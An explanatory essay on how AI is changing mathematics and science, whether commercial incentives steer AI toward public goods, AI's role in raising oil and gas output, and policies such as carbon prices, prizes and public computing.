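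The formula assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same way. dynomight doubts that they will, and compares proofs that are easy to produce to batteries that suddenly cost 1% as much. People would find new uses for the batteries and redesign the energy system, as well as save money on the ones they already buy. In mathematics, OpenAI could try 4,000 problems at once, which no mathematician would have planned to do by hand, because each attempt took few resources.

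Economists disagree about how much bottlenecks will limit growth. According to Bazzichi and colleagues, several models predict that the steps AI can't improve will hold back the rest. A model by Davidson and colleagues (2026) allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. The formula is compatible with both views, because the maximum gain is tenfold if AI's share of the work stays at 90% but a hundredfold if it reaches 99%.

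### Whether mathematics predicts other fields

Mathematics has three advantages for AI that most sciences lack. Its problems are precisely stated, so a model can work on thousands of them without anyone explaining what would count as an answer. Checking an answer also takes little effort, and nobody has to run an experiment. METR notes that most scientific work can't be judged by a single number, but that when it can, checking the result usually takes little effort.

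Solving a famous problem does not always speed up the field around it. In *Open problems, open mathematics*, Auffinger (2026) suggests that mathematicians look at what has happened in neighbouring fields. Auffinger has spent much of the past decade talking to biologists and finds their culture and incentives almost completely different from those of mathematicians. Biology had a major AI success with AlphaFold, but five years later experimenters determine protein structures at about the same rate as before.

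Supporters of the opposite view can point to simulation, which gives other sciences a partial substitute for Lean. A model can test a wing, a crystal or a forecasting method on a computer thousands of times before anyone builds or uses it. This works well where the simulation is accurate, but the theory behind a simulation may be wrong or incomplete. For instance, the calculations behind GNoME's crystals could not show whether a chemist could make the crystals.

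Automated laboratories address the bottleneck by making experiments faster. If thinking, reading and analysis take 30% of a project's time and experiments take 70%, an AI that speeds up only the first part can't make the project more than 1.4 times faster. If robots could also speed up experiments that take 40% of the project's time, the limit would rise to 3.3 times. Most of the remaining work would be experiments that depend on slow natural processes, as many drug trials do.

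The best argument that progress in mathematics predicts progress in other fields is that the models are general. Unlike AlphaFold, the models that proved theorems in 2026 can also write software, read papers and find security flaws. METR's figures on security flaws show that a sharp acceleration can occur outside mathematics, though security is also a field where a computer can often test a finding. Some of the new mathematics may also be directly useful in other sciences, as Aaronson expects.

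METR's results on optimisation make it harder to predict which fields will speed up. A computer can test a change to Stockfish by playing 20,000 games, without human judgement, yet AI has hardly helped. Easy checking therefore does not guarantee faster progress. METR suggests that people may have spent less on optimisation, that models may find it harder, or that companies may be hiding their progress. It is also possible that years of work have left few large improvements to find in programs like Stockfish, whereas nobody had seriously tried many of the ideas that solved open problems.

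AI's success in mathematics is a good reason to expect gains in theoretical physics and computer science, where much of the work is also proof and calculation. It is also a good reason to expect more and better ideas in laboratory sciences, but those fields will produce results much faster only if testing speeds up too.

### How mathematics itself could stall

Even in mathematics, more theorems might not mean more progress. In August 2026, at a meeting hosted by OpenAI, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt described a future in which AI becomes superhuman at mathematics and the field stalls anyway. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) stresses that he is describing what could happen if some current trends continued, not making a prediction.

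The scenario starts from events that had already happened. The number of papers was rising fast, while mathematicians were asking and answering fewer questions on MathOverflow, a website where they help one another. Three groups had found very similar proofs of the same conjecture at almost the same time, and two of the groups said AI had found their proofs. AI companies were also using their models to reproduce one another's results. Repeating results in this way uses time and computing but adds little to mathematics.

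In Litt's version of 2027, universities still reward people for papers and solved conjectures, so the best career strategy is to ask an agent to choose conjectures, attempt them and check the proofs. A mathematician can produce several correct papers a day this way without learning anything, and hardly anyone reads them. People also stop discussing unfinished work, because a model can complete it from a few key ideas. Several colleagues had already told Litt that they no longer discuss theirs.

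In the scenario, AI can cheaply turn old papers into formal proofs by 2028, and it finds and repairs many mistakes. But a formal proof may differ from the paper's argument, so mathematicians can trust an old theorem without knowing whether the original argument works. From 2029, models also develop theories and pose conjectures. Litt asks who would engage with that work and how anyone would train the next generation.

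Whether this counts as a stall depends on the purpose of mathematics. In Litt's future, theorems would accumulate enormously faster, but people's understanding of mathematics could decline. The public might still benefit if AI models could use the new theorems to design better drugs or batteries, even though nobody understood the proofs. Litt's scenario is therefore a stronger reason to think that human mathematics could stall than to think that its applications would.

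Events since August only partly fit the scenario. Alpöge released a proof that nobody could explain, as Litt might have feared, but within days people were shortening it, and hundreds of mathematicians went to hear a lecture about it. *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026), a more hopeful essay, considers how the profession's institutions could deepen human understanding as AI changes research. One obvious change would be to give people as much credit for explaining an AI's proof as for prompting an AI to find one.

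## Whether commercial incentives steer AI toward public goods

Whoever pays for the computing usually decides what an AI system works on, and most of that money now comes from companies that have to earn it back. *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026), a Heatmap essay by the investor Andrew Beebe, cites forecasts that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft will spend a combined $745 billion on infrastructure in 2026. A theorem or a tonne of avoided carbon dioxide may be worth a lot to the public, but a company's choices depend on how much of that value it can collect.

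### Private and social returns

Economists call the benefit to everyone the social return, and the part the investor collects the private return. Suppose a firm is considering two research projects that each cost 20. Project A, perhaps a way to make cement without emissions, is worth 100 to society, but the firm could collect only 10. Project B, perhaps better software for targeting advertisements, is worth 30 to society and 25 to the firm. After costs, society would gain 80 from A and only 10 from B. The firm would lose 10 on A and earn 5 on B, so it funds only B.

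Now suppose AI cuts the cost of each project to 8. The firm would earn 2 on A and 17 on B, so both are worth doing. Cheaper research can therefore make it profitable for companies to take on projects they used to neglect. But if the firm has enough computing power for only one project, it still picks B, and if it has ten more projects like B, it will do all of them before A. The companies' spending on data centres suggests that they expect to find profitable uses for much more computing than they have now.

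Private cancer research shows a similar bias. Drug companies usually file patents before trials begin, so long trials leave them fewer years of protected sales. With a 20-year patent, a drug that needs 15 years of trials has at most five years of protected sales. Trials take longest for drugs that prevent cancer or treat it early, because researchers must wait longer to see whether the drugs extend life. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, found less research on cancers that patients survive for longer. The gap was smaller when public money paid for the trials. They estimated that American patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research. An AI that designs drugs faster would not remove this bias, because the trials would still be long.

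*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models how companies choose between improving clean and dirty technologies. In the model, researchers work on the technology where improvements earn the most, which is often the one that already has the larger market. If that is the dirty one, it attracts more research and gets further ahead. A carbon tax and subsidies for clean research can reverse this, and under some conditions the government can end these policies once the clean technology has caught up.

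That result is theoretical, but carmakers seem to behave similarly. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion and colleagues, 2016) found that carmakers innovate more in clean technologies when fuel prices are higher, and that firms with a history of dirty inventions tend to keep making them. AI makes both clean and dirty research cheaper, which by itself gives a company no reason to switch from one to the other.

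### Why companies give results away

OpenAI tried about 4,000 open problems in pure mathematics and published its results for free, and Google DeepMind gave away AlphaFold's predictions. This seems to conflict with the example, which implies that AI companies would ignore pure mathematics because nobody buys theorems. Either these companies are more generous than the example assumes, or they benefit from this work in ways other than sales.

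AI developers cannot sell a theorem, but at least for now they benefit substantially from proving one. A famous proof shows customers and investors what a model can do, and probably helps to attract researchers. Mathematics also provides problems whose answers a machine can check, which are valuable for training. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem and does not intend to claim the $1 million prize, so the prize money cannot have been the reason.

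That may not last, because publicity is worth less once every major company has similar results. The five-hundredth solved problem on a list will not make headlines around the world as the first solution to a prize problem did. The motive is also weakest where a result has commercial value. METR, for example, suspects that companies may be hiding improvements that make their models cheaper. DeepMind became less open when it published AlphaFold 3 in 2024, a version that can also predict how proteins bind to drug-like molecules. It at first withheld the code, then released it six months later for non-commercial use, while its sister company Isomorphic Labs uses the technology to design drugs.

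However, companies cannot take back what they have published, so anyone can build on a public proof or protein structure even if the company later becomes secretive. Outsiders can also afford more of this work each year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a project that needs $1 million of computing today would need about $77,000 next year and $6,000 the year after. A university or charity could then pay for project A itself. These savings apply only to work that today's models can already do, since the newest models remain expensive.

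### The Fields Medallists' declaration

Many leading mathematicians think that even the published proofs serve the companies better than mathematics. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) posted a declaration in which 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the field, call the goals of AI companies and mathematicians "severely misaligned". He posted it on 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. The signatories range from Pierre Deligne, who won the medal in 1978, to Yu Deng, who won it in 2026.

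The medallists argue that solving a problem used to be a good sign of new understanding. A proof came with ideas, which other mathematicians discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. Supervisors also gave students problems mainly to develop their skills. Companies that treat problems as a benchmark can produce answers without the understanding, and too quickly to explain them properly or credit earlier work. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could "destroy fertile ground". They add that ideas conceived by AI will never become fully alive unless mathematicians are willing to develop them.

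A proof's answer and its explanation are both valuable to the public. A company gets most of its publicity from announcing the answer, so it has less reason to pay for the explanation. But companies evidently see some value in explaining a result too, since Anthropic staff helped release the shorter Riemann proof with its guide for human readers. The declaration is good evidence of what leading mathematicians want from their field, but its signatories did not measure how companies divide their spending.

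In *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), András Juhász of the University of Oxford defends the use of AI. Juhász asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could find a cure within weeks by using AI, but refuse because they value the experience of running experiments. Juhász argues that anyone who wants to keep AI away from mathematical problems that matter to the public has to say what the public gains from that, and that it is hard to justify paying people to study problems that don't matter. A readable proof also gives others new techniques to study, and most solved problems lead to deeper ones.

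This is a strong argument against the proposal by some mathematicians to ban AI from certain problems. But the medallists do not ask for a ban. They write that AI could enhance and accelerate real mathematical study, depending on what the people who control it decide. Juhász's argument is also strongest for proofs that people can read, because much of a proof's value comes from understanding it, while a cure helps patients even if no doctor understands it.

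Mark Braverman of Princeton University wants mathematicians to take more responsibility for those decisions. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) writes that difficulty used to largely determine what counted as important. Now that machines can produce proofs easily, mathematicians have to say openly which questions are worth asking. They can do so without owning any computers, although a company with its own computers can ignore them. Keeping people in the field would not be expensive, since Braverman estimates that the US academic research community in mathematics has roughly 8,000 people.

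### AI in oil and gas

In climate work, companies may have more reason to use AI against the public interest. Peter Freudenstein of AlgorithmWatch CH, a Swiss advocacy group, cites a new study in *The truth behind AI's climate claims* (2026) and argues that AI now does more to raise oil and gas output than to reduce emissions. The study is almost certainly a paper published in *npj Climate Action* in summer 2026 by former Microsoft employees Will and Holly Alpine, independent researcher Nathan Geldner, and Maksym Chepeliev of Purdue University.

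Oil companies use AI to find deposits, place wells and extract more from existing fields. If this lowers the cost of producing oil, the price may fall and people may burn more of it. *AI's climate problem is worse than we thought* (Atkin, 2026) describes how researchers collected evidence of how much AI can raise productivity in fossil fuels and in renewable energy. They then entered these gains into a model of the world economy and ran 64 scenarios with different combinations of them.

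In scenarios where AI improved both the fossil fuel and renewable energy industries, yearly emissions rose by 470 million to 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is 1.2–4.8% of the world's energy-related emissions in 2024, according to Public Citizen's *New Peer-Reviewed Study Finds that AI Boosts Fossil Fuels More than Renewables*, and about 2.6 to 10 times the IEA's estimate of data centre emissions that year. Holly Alpine told Axios that emissions fell only in scenarios where AI did not raise fossil fuel productivity (*AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions*, 2026).

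One likely reason for the imbalance is that the fossil fuel industry is so much larger. Suppose a country gets 80 units of energy from fossil fuels and 20 from renewables, and AI raises the output of each by 5%. That adds four units of fossil energy and one of renewable. Even if the extra renewable energy replaced a unit of fossil energy, fossil fuel use would still rise by three units.

The study does not support Freudenstein's wording, though. He writes about what AI is doing now, but the results are modelled effects, not measured emissions, as TechRepublic's *Could AI Increase Fossil Fuel Emissions in APAC Oil and Gas?* (2026) points out. The oil and gas estimates also start from gains that the companies themselves reported, according to Grist's *AI could help fossil fuel companies create more emissions*. For example, Devon Energy reported a 25% improvement in production after it began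 monitoring its rigs with machine learning, according to Sierra Club's *The Hidden AI Carbon Emissions That Aren’t Being Counted*. Companies tend to publicise their best results, and other changes may have contributed to them. The IEA's estimate of what AI could save has a similar weakness, because it also scales up individual successes.

The model leaves out breakthroughs such as fusion or long-term energy storage. Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute, who advised the researchers, told Axios that he didn't know how anyone would model them. That is a reasonable explanation, but the study therefore compares small improvements with small improvements and provides little evidence about the inventions that optimists hope for. The Alpines also run a campaign on this subject. Jon Koomey, an energy researcher who was not involved, told Grist that their conclusions seem solid, although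 nobody yet knows the net effect for sure.

Other research supports the direction of the result more than its size. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) cites a study of 2022 data in which the digital sector invested four times as much in oil and gas as in renewable and nuclear energy. It also cites an industry estimate that AI and other digital tools can cut the cost of oil and gas production by 10–20%. *Counting own goals* (2026) describes close links between the two industries but finds too little evidence to say that digital technology generally increases oil production.

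*Counting own goals* also shows how easily such estimates can become too large. It starts from a forecast by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that companies could extract 470 to 1,000 billion extra barrels from existing fields by 2050, an average of 18 to 38 billion a year. The upper annual figure is about as much oil as the world now uses in a year. Much of the extra oil would probably replace oil from other fields, so counting all of it as extra emissions would overstate the increase.

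A single contract is easier to assess. In 2019 Microsoft and ExxonMobil said their partnership could raise ExxonMobil's output by up to 50,000 barrels a day. At the emissions per barrel implied by *Counting own goals*, the extra oil would add about 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year if output rose by the full amount and none of this oil replaced other oil. The contract has the same gap between private and social returns as the example, because both companies can profit from it while everyone shares the harm from the warming.

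It is unclear whether AI will raise or cut emissions overall, even with the larger savings that Stern and colleagues think possible by 2035. LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually* compares those savings with data centres' power use, not with the extra oil and gas that AI might help to produce. The savings also require deliberate effort, whereas oil companies already have a reason to use AI because cheaper production raises their profits.

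### Jensen Huang and Noah Gordon

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein that the world will use a lot more fossil fuel in four or five years. But he thinks the world has never been better prepared to move to sustainable energy, and he advised anyone who wants to make progress on climate change to "lean into AI". *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026) summarises his reasoning as a short-term rise in fossil fuel use followed by faster investment in sustainable energy. Huang mentioned solar, nuclear and hydroelectric power as possibilities, but did not say which technology would succeed.

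Noah Gordon replied in Jacobin in October, comparing Huang's promise to the early climate models of the economist William Nordhaus, which gave future damage much less weight than present costs. If an economist discounts the future by 5% a year, for example, $100 of damage in 50 years counts as about $9 today. In 2013 Nordhaus also assumed that a "backstop technology" would eventually be able to replace all fossil fuels. Gordon thinks Huang similarly relies on a future solution that he doesn't specify.

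Gordon accepts that nobody can fully describe a technology that does not exist yet, and that Huang is not necessarily dishonest. Gordon's main objection is that commercial incentives may prevent even a well-meaning AI company from slowing down or changing direction, because its competitors would overtake it. In the example, a firm that chose A out of public spirit would earn 15 less than a rival that chose B, and would have less money for its next model.

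Gordon doubts that an invention will arrive and spread in time, but Huang's argument does not depend only on inventions. He also expects demand from AI to bring more investment in existing energy sources. His argument is easier to test, because if he is right, clean power will grow faster than data centres' use of fossil fuels. He also has a commercial interest in the answer, since Nvidia sells AI chips. *Counting own goals* quotes a source who says that oil and gas exploration was one of the first uses of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

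Jacobin proposes putting AI under public control. This would remove the pressure to earn a profit, but a government can also prefer project B. Axios lists two state-controlled companies, Aramco and ADNOC, among the oil producers that say AI helps them find or recover more oil. Public control would help the climate only if the public body in charge wanted to lower emissions and had the power to pursue that goal.

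### The investor's case for AI and clean energy

In the Heatmap essay, Beebe argues that the future climate benefits justify the risks. He begins with the drawbacks, including a rise of more than 50% in Google's emissions over five years and a gas plant of nearly a gigawatt that will power one of its Texas data centres. He weighs these against Google's contrail trial with American Airlines.

Contrail avoidance shows that AI can help, but it is an odd example for an investor to choose. An airline that changes its routes may burn slightly more fuel, and passengers don't pay it for the warming it avoids. Contrail avoidance is therefore much closer to project A than to project B. Google could pay for a trial, but airlines have little reason to avoid contrails every day unless a government or customer rewards them.

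Geothermal energy is a better example of commercial incentives serving a public good. Latitude Media's *AI-fueled geothermal and the edge of the possible* reports that Beebe, a managing director at Obvious Ventures, led a $30 million investment round in Zanskar, which uses AI to find underground heat. A company that finds a good site can sell the electricity, so it keeps much of the benefit. Beebe has a financial interest in persuading others that such companies will succeed, but the investment shows that some climate projects can attract private money without a new policy.

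James Joaquin, a co-founder of Obvious Ventures, wrote that most venture capital is going to language models for office productivity, while his firm funds models trained on chemistry, physics and biology, according to Heatmap. His account supports the sceptics' view of where most money goes. It also explains why a few investors see an opportunity in projects that others neglect.

AI companies could also help by buying clean power. The environmental writer Ted Nordhaus argues in *Could AI Save the Planet?* (2026) that the data centre boom offers remarkable opportunities for the US electricity grid and for clean technology. Early customers who sign long contracts can get a new type of power station built when banks consider it too risky, and later customers may then pay less.

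Buying carbon-free electricity reduces emissions only if the purchase adds clean power to the grid. MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026) describes a technology company that claimed its data centre would run on carbon-free electricity from an existing nuclear plant. The plant's output did not rise, so its other customers had to get their power from elsewhere on a grid where coal and gas supply nearly 60% of electricity. If the data centre took 100 megawatts and the replacement power matched that mix, about 60 megawatts would come from fossil fuels, though the company would report none.

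Some people in the industry think what AI is used for matters less than critics suggest. Brian Janous, a former Microsoft employee who now runs a data centre developer, told Axios that clean technology will win anyway, so people should concentrate on what AI can do for it. If he is right, AI in oil fields may only delay the shift to clean technology. But a delay still matters, because the carbon dioxide emitted in the meantime keeps warming the planet.

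### Four policies that would change the example

Governments and donors can raise the private return on project A, lower its cost or make project B less profitable. The table uses invented amounts to show how four policies could do this. In every row but the first, AI has already cut each project's cost to 8.

| Situation | Firm collects from A | Firm pays for A | Profit on A | Profit on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
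| Before AI | 10 | 20 | −10 | 5 |
| With AI, no policy | 10 | 8 | 2 | 17 |
| Carbon price | 20 | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Advance purchase of 20 | 30 | 8 | 22 | 17 |
| Prize of 20, four equal rivals | 15 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| Public computing | 10 | 0 | 10 | 17 |

**A carbon price** makes polluters pay for each tonne they emit. If A cuts emissions, its users owe less, so they will pay the firm more for it, 10 more in the table. If B is a tool for oil companies, the carbon price also lowers its value by 10, and A becomes the better choice for the firm. The policy doesn't raise what the firm can earn from a theorem or a monsoon forecast, because neither directly reduces what a polluter owes.

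There is some evidence that carbon prices redirect research. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, estimated that the European Union's carbon market raised low-carbon innovation by as much as 10% among the companies it covered. The effect was modest, and the carbon price was low for much of the period they studied.

A carbon price may matter more if AI speeds up economic growth. John Sterman and Jennifer Turliuk used a climate simulator to estimate that expected warming in 2100 would rise from 3.3°C to 3.6°C if AI eventually made the world economy 25% larger, according to MIT Sloan. They argue that a meaningful carbon price would also direct more AI research toward climate solutions. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) reports that AI adds to emissions without stricter climate policies. In its baseline, the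 average world carbon price is $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year, which would bring it to only about $43 in 2100.

Carbon prices can also put people out of work. *The AI trilemma* points out that polluting industries often provide well-paid work for people without graduate degrees, and that moving people and money into cleaner industries takes time. Governments that want a high carbon price may therefore have to spend some of the revenue on the people it would harm.

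An **advance purchase commitment** is a promise to buy a product if someone makes it. A commitment worth 20 raises the profit on A to 22, above the profit on B. But the buyer pays only if the firm succeeds, so a firm that thinks it has a 50% chance values the promise at only 10 and still prefers B. The buyer would have to promise more than 30 to make A the better choice.

In the best-known case, donors pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that manufacturers developed three vaccines under the scheme and that more than 150 million children received them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Some of these children would probably have received a vaccine anyway, and the scheme was for a product already close to completion. The case is therefore better evidence that a commitment can expand supply than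 that it can produce a new invention.

Technology companies have tried the same approach for carbon removal. In 2022 Alphabet, Meta, Stripe and two other companies pledged $925 million to a new fund called Frontier. The fund gives carbon removal companies a customer, which Gordon says they lack. At $500 a tonne, the original pledge would remove 1.85 million tonnes in total, about 1% of what data centres emitted in 2024. The main hope is that early purchases will bring down the price.

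**A prize** rewards only the winner. If four equally good firms compete for a prize of 20, each can expect to win 5 on average, so A still earns less than B. The prize would have to exceed 60 for A to earn more. Both calculations assume that each firm could collect its original 10 even if it lost. Four firms might also pay for the same work. However, the sponsor does not have to guess in advance who will succeed, and can require the winner to publish the result.

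Prizes may attract competitors more through recognition than money. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) examines a century of prizes for English farm machinery and finds that medals mattered more than cash. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem fits that pattern, since the company spent more than the prize was worth and gave up its claim to it. A well-known list of climate problems might attract AI companies in the same way if outsiders could check the answers and the companies wanted the recognition.

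**Public computing** lets researchers work on A without using the firm's computers. The firm still earns more from B in the table, but that no longer matters because A does not compete with B for computing power. Universities could carry out A even if no firm wanted to. Unlike a carbon price, public computing can help with theorems, weather forecasts or neglected diseases. But officials have to choose which projects get computing time, and they may choose badly.

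The Genesis Mission is the largest current attempt in the United States. It began in November 2025 with a presidential order to connect the Department of Energy's supercomputers and scientific data with AI models. The order's priorities include nuclear energy, critical materials and biotechnology, but not climate change. Some of the work, such as the catalyst project that SLAC will lead, could still cut emissions. Nobody has yet published evidence that the mission has raised research productivity, and the deadline for its goal of doubling productivity is a decade away.

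Older public projects give a better idea of what such spending can do. AlphaFold and most AI weather models were trained on free public data, and public and charitable money helped pay for India's monsoon forecasts. The public projects mainly supplied data and a way to reach users, so computing time alone may achieve less.

### Who can use the strongest models

Cheap computing helps outsiders much less if companies keep their best models to themselves. OpenAI used an unreleased model for its October results, and Alpöge, who led the work on the Riemann proof, works at Anthropic. People at these companies can choose problems for a model that other researchers cannot use, which affects which problems get attention and who gets the credit.

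So far, outsiders have usually caught up quickly. Alpöge solved five of OpenAI's ten August problems in a day with a Claude model that was already in use. Epoch AI was testing GPT-6 Astra by September, about a month after OpenAI announced results from an internal version. In November, three computer scientists used Astra's successor to find their algorithm for minimum spanning trees. A delay of a few months matters little to society if a problem has been open for decades, but it can determine who solves the problem first.

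The cost of using a model can be a longer-lasting barrier. At the *FrontierMath Erdős* limit of $300 per attempt, trying 4,000 problems would cost up to $1.2 million. That is a small sum for OpenAI but more than most mathematics departments could spend. A company can try every problem on a list and publish the successes, while a researcher who can afford ten attempts has to choose carefully.

Some researchers cannot afford even ordinary paid services. Alice Barbora Tumpach, a mathematician affiliated with Lille University, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (2026) that she has no professional AI account. She says resources, reputation and contacts matter more than good ideas for an academic career in mathematics, and she now counts access to strong AI models among those resources. She adds that many mathematicians helped train these models by writing original problems,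 often because they needed the money. She proposes that every paper state which resources its author had.

Companies have a legitimate reason to release some models slowly, since a model that can find security flaws could help attackers as well as defenders. But a company could still give selected outside scientists early, supervised access. OpenAI's pilot programme gave academics free access to ChatGPT, which helps those who cannot pay but does not include the company's unreleased models.

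Oil companies can usually afford the most advanced AI. Clara Vondrich of Public Citizen complains that access to it "goes to the highest bidder", and says technology companies sell oil producers tools designed to speed up production. Chevron is building a gas plant in Texas to power Microsoft's data centres, and one of its executives told analysts that Chevron would use some of that computing for its own AI, according to Grist.
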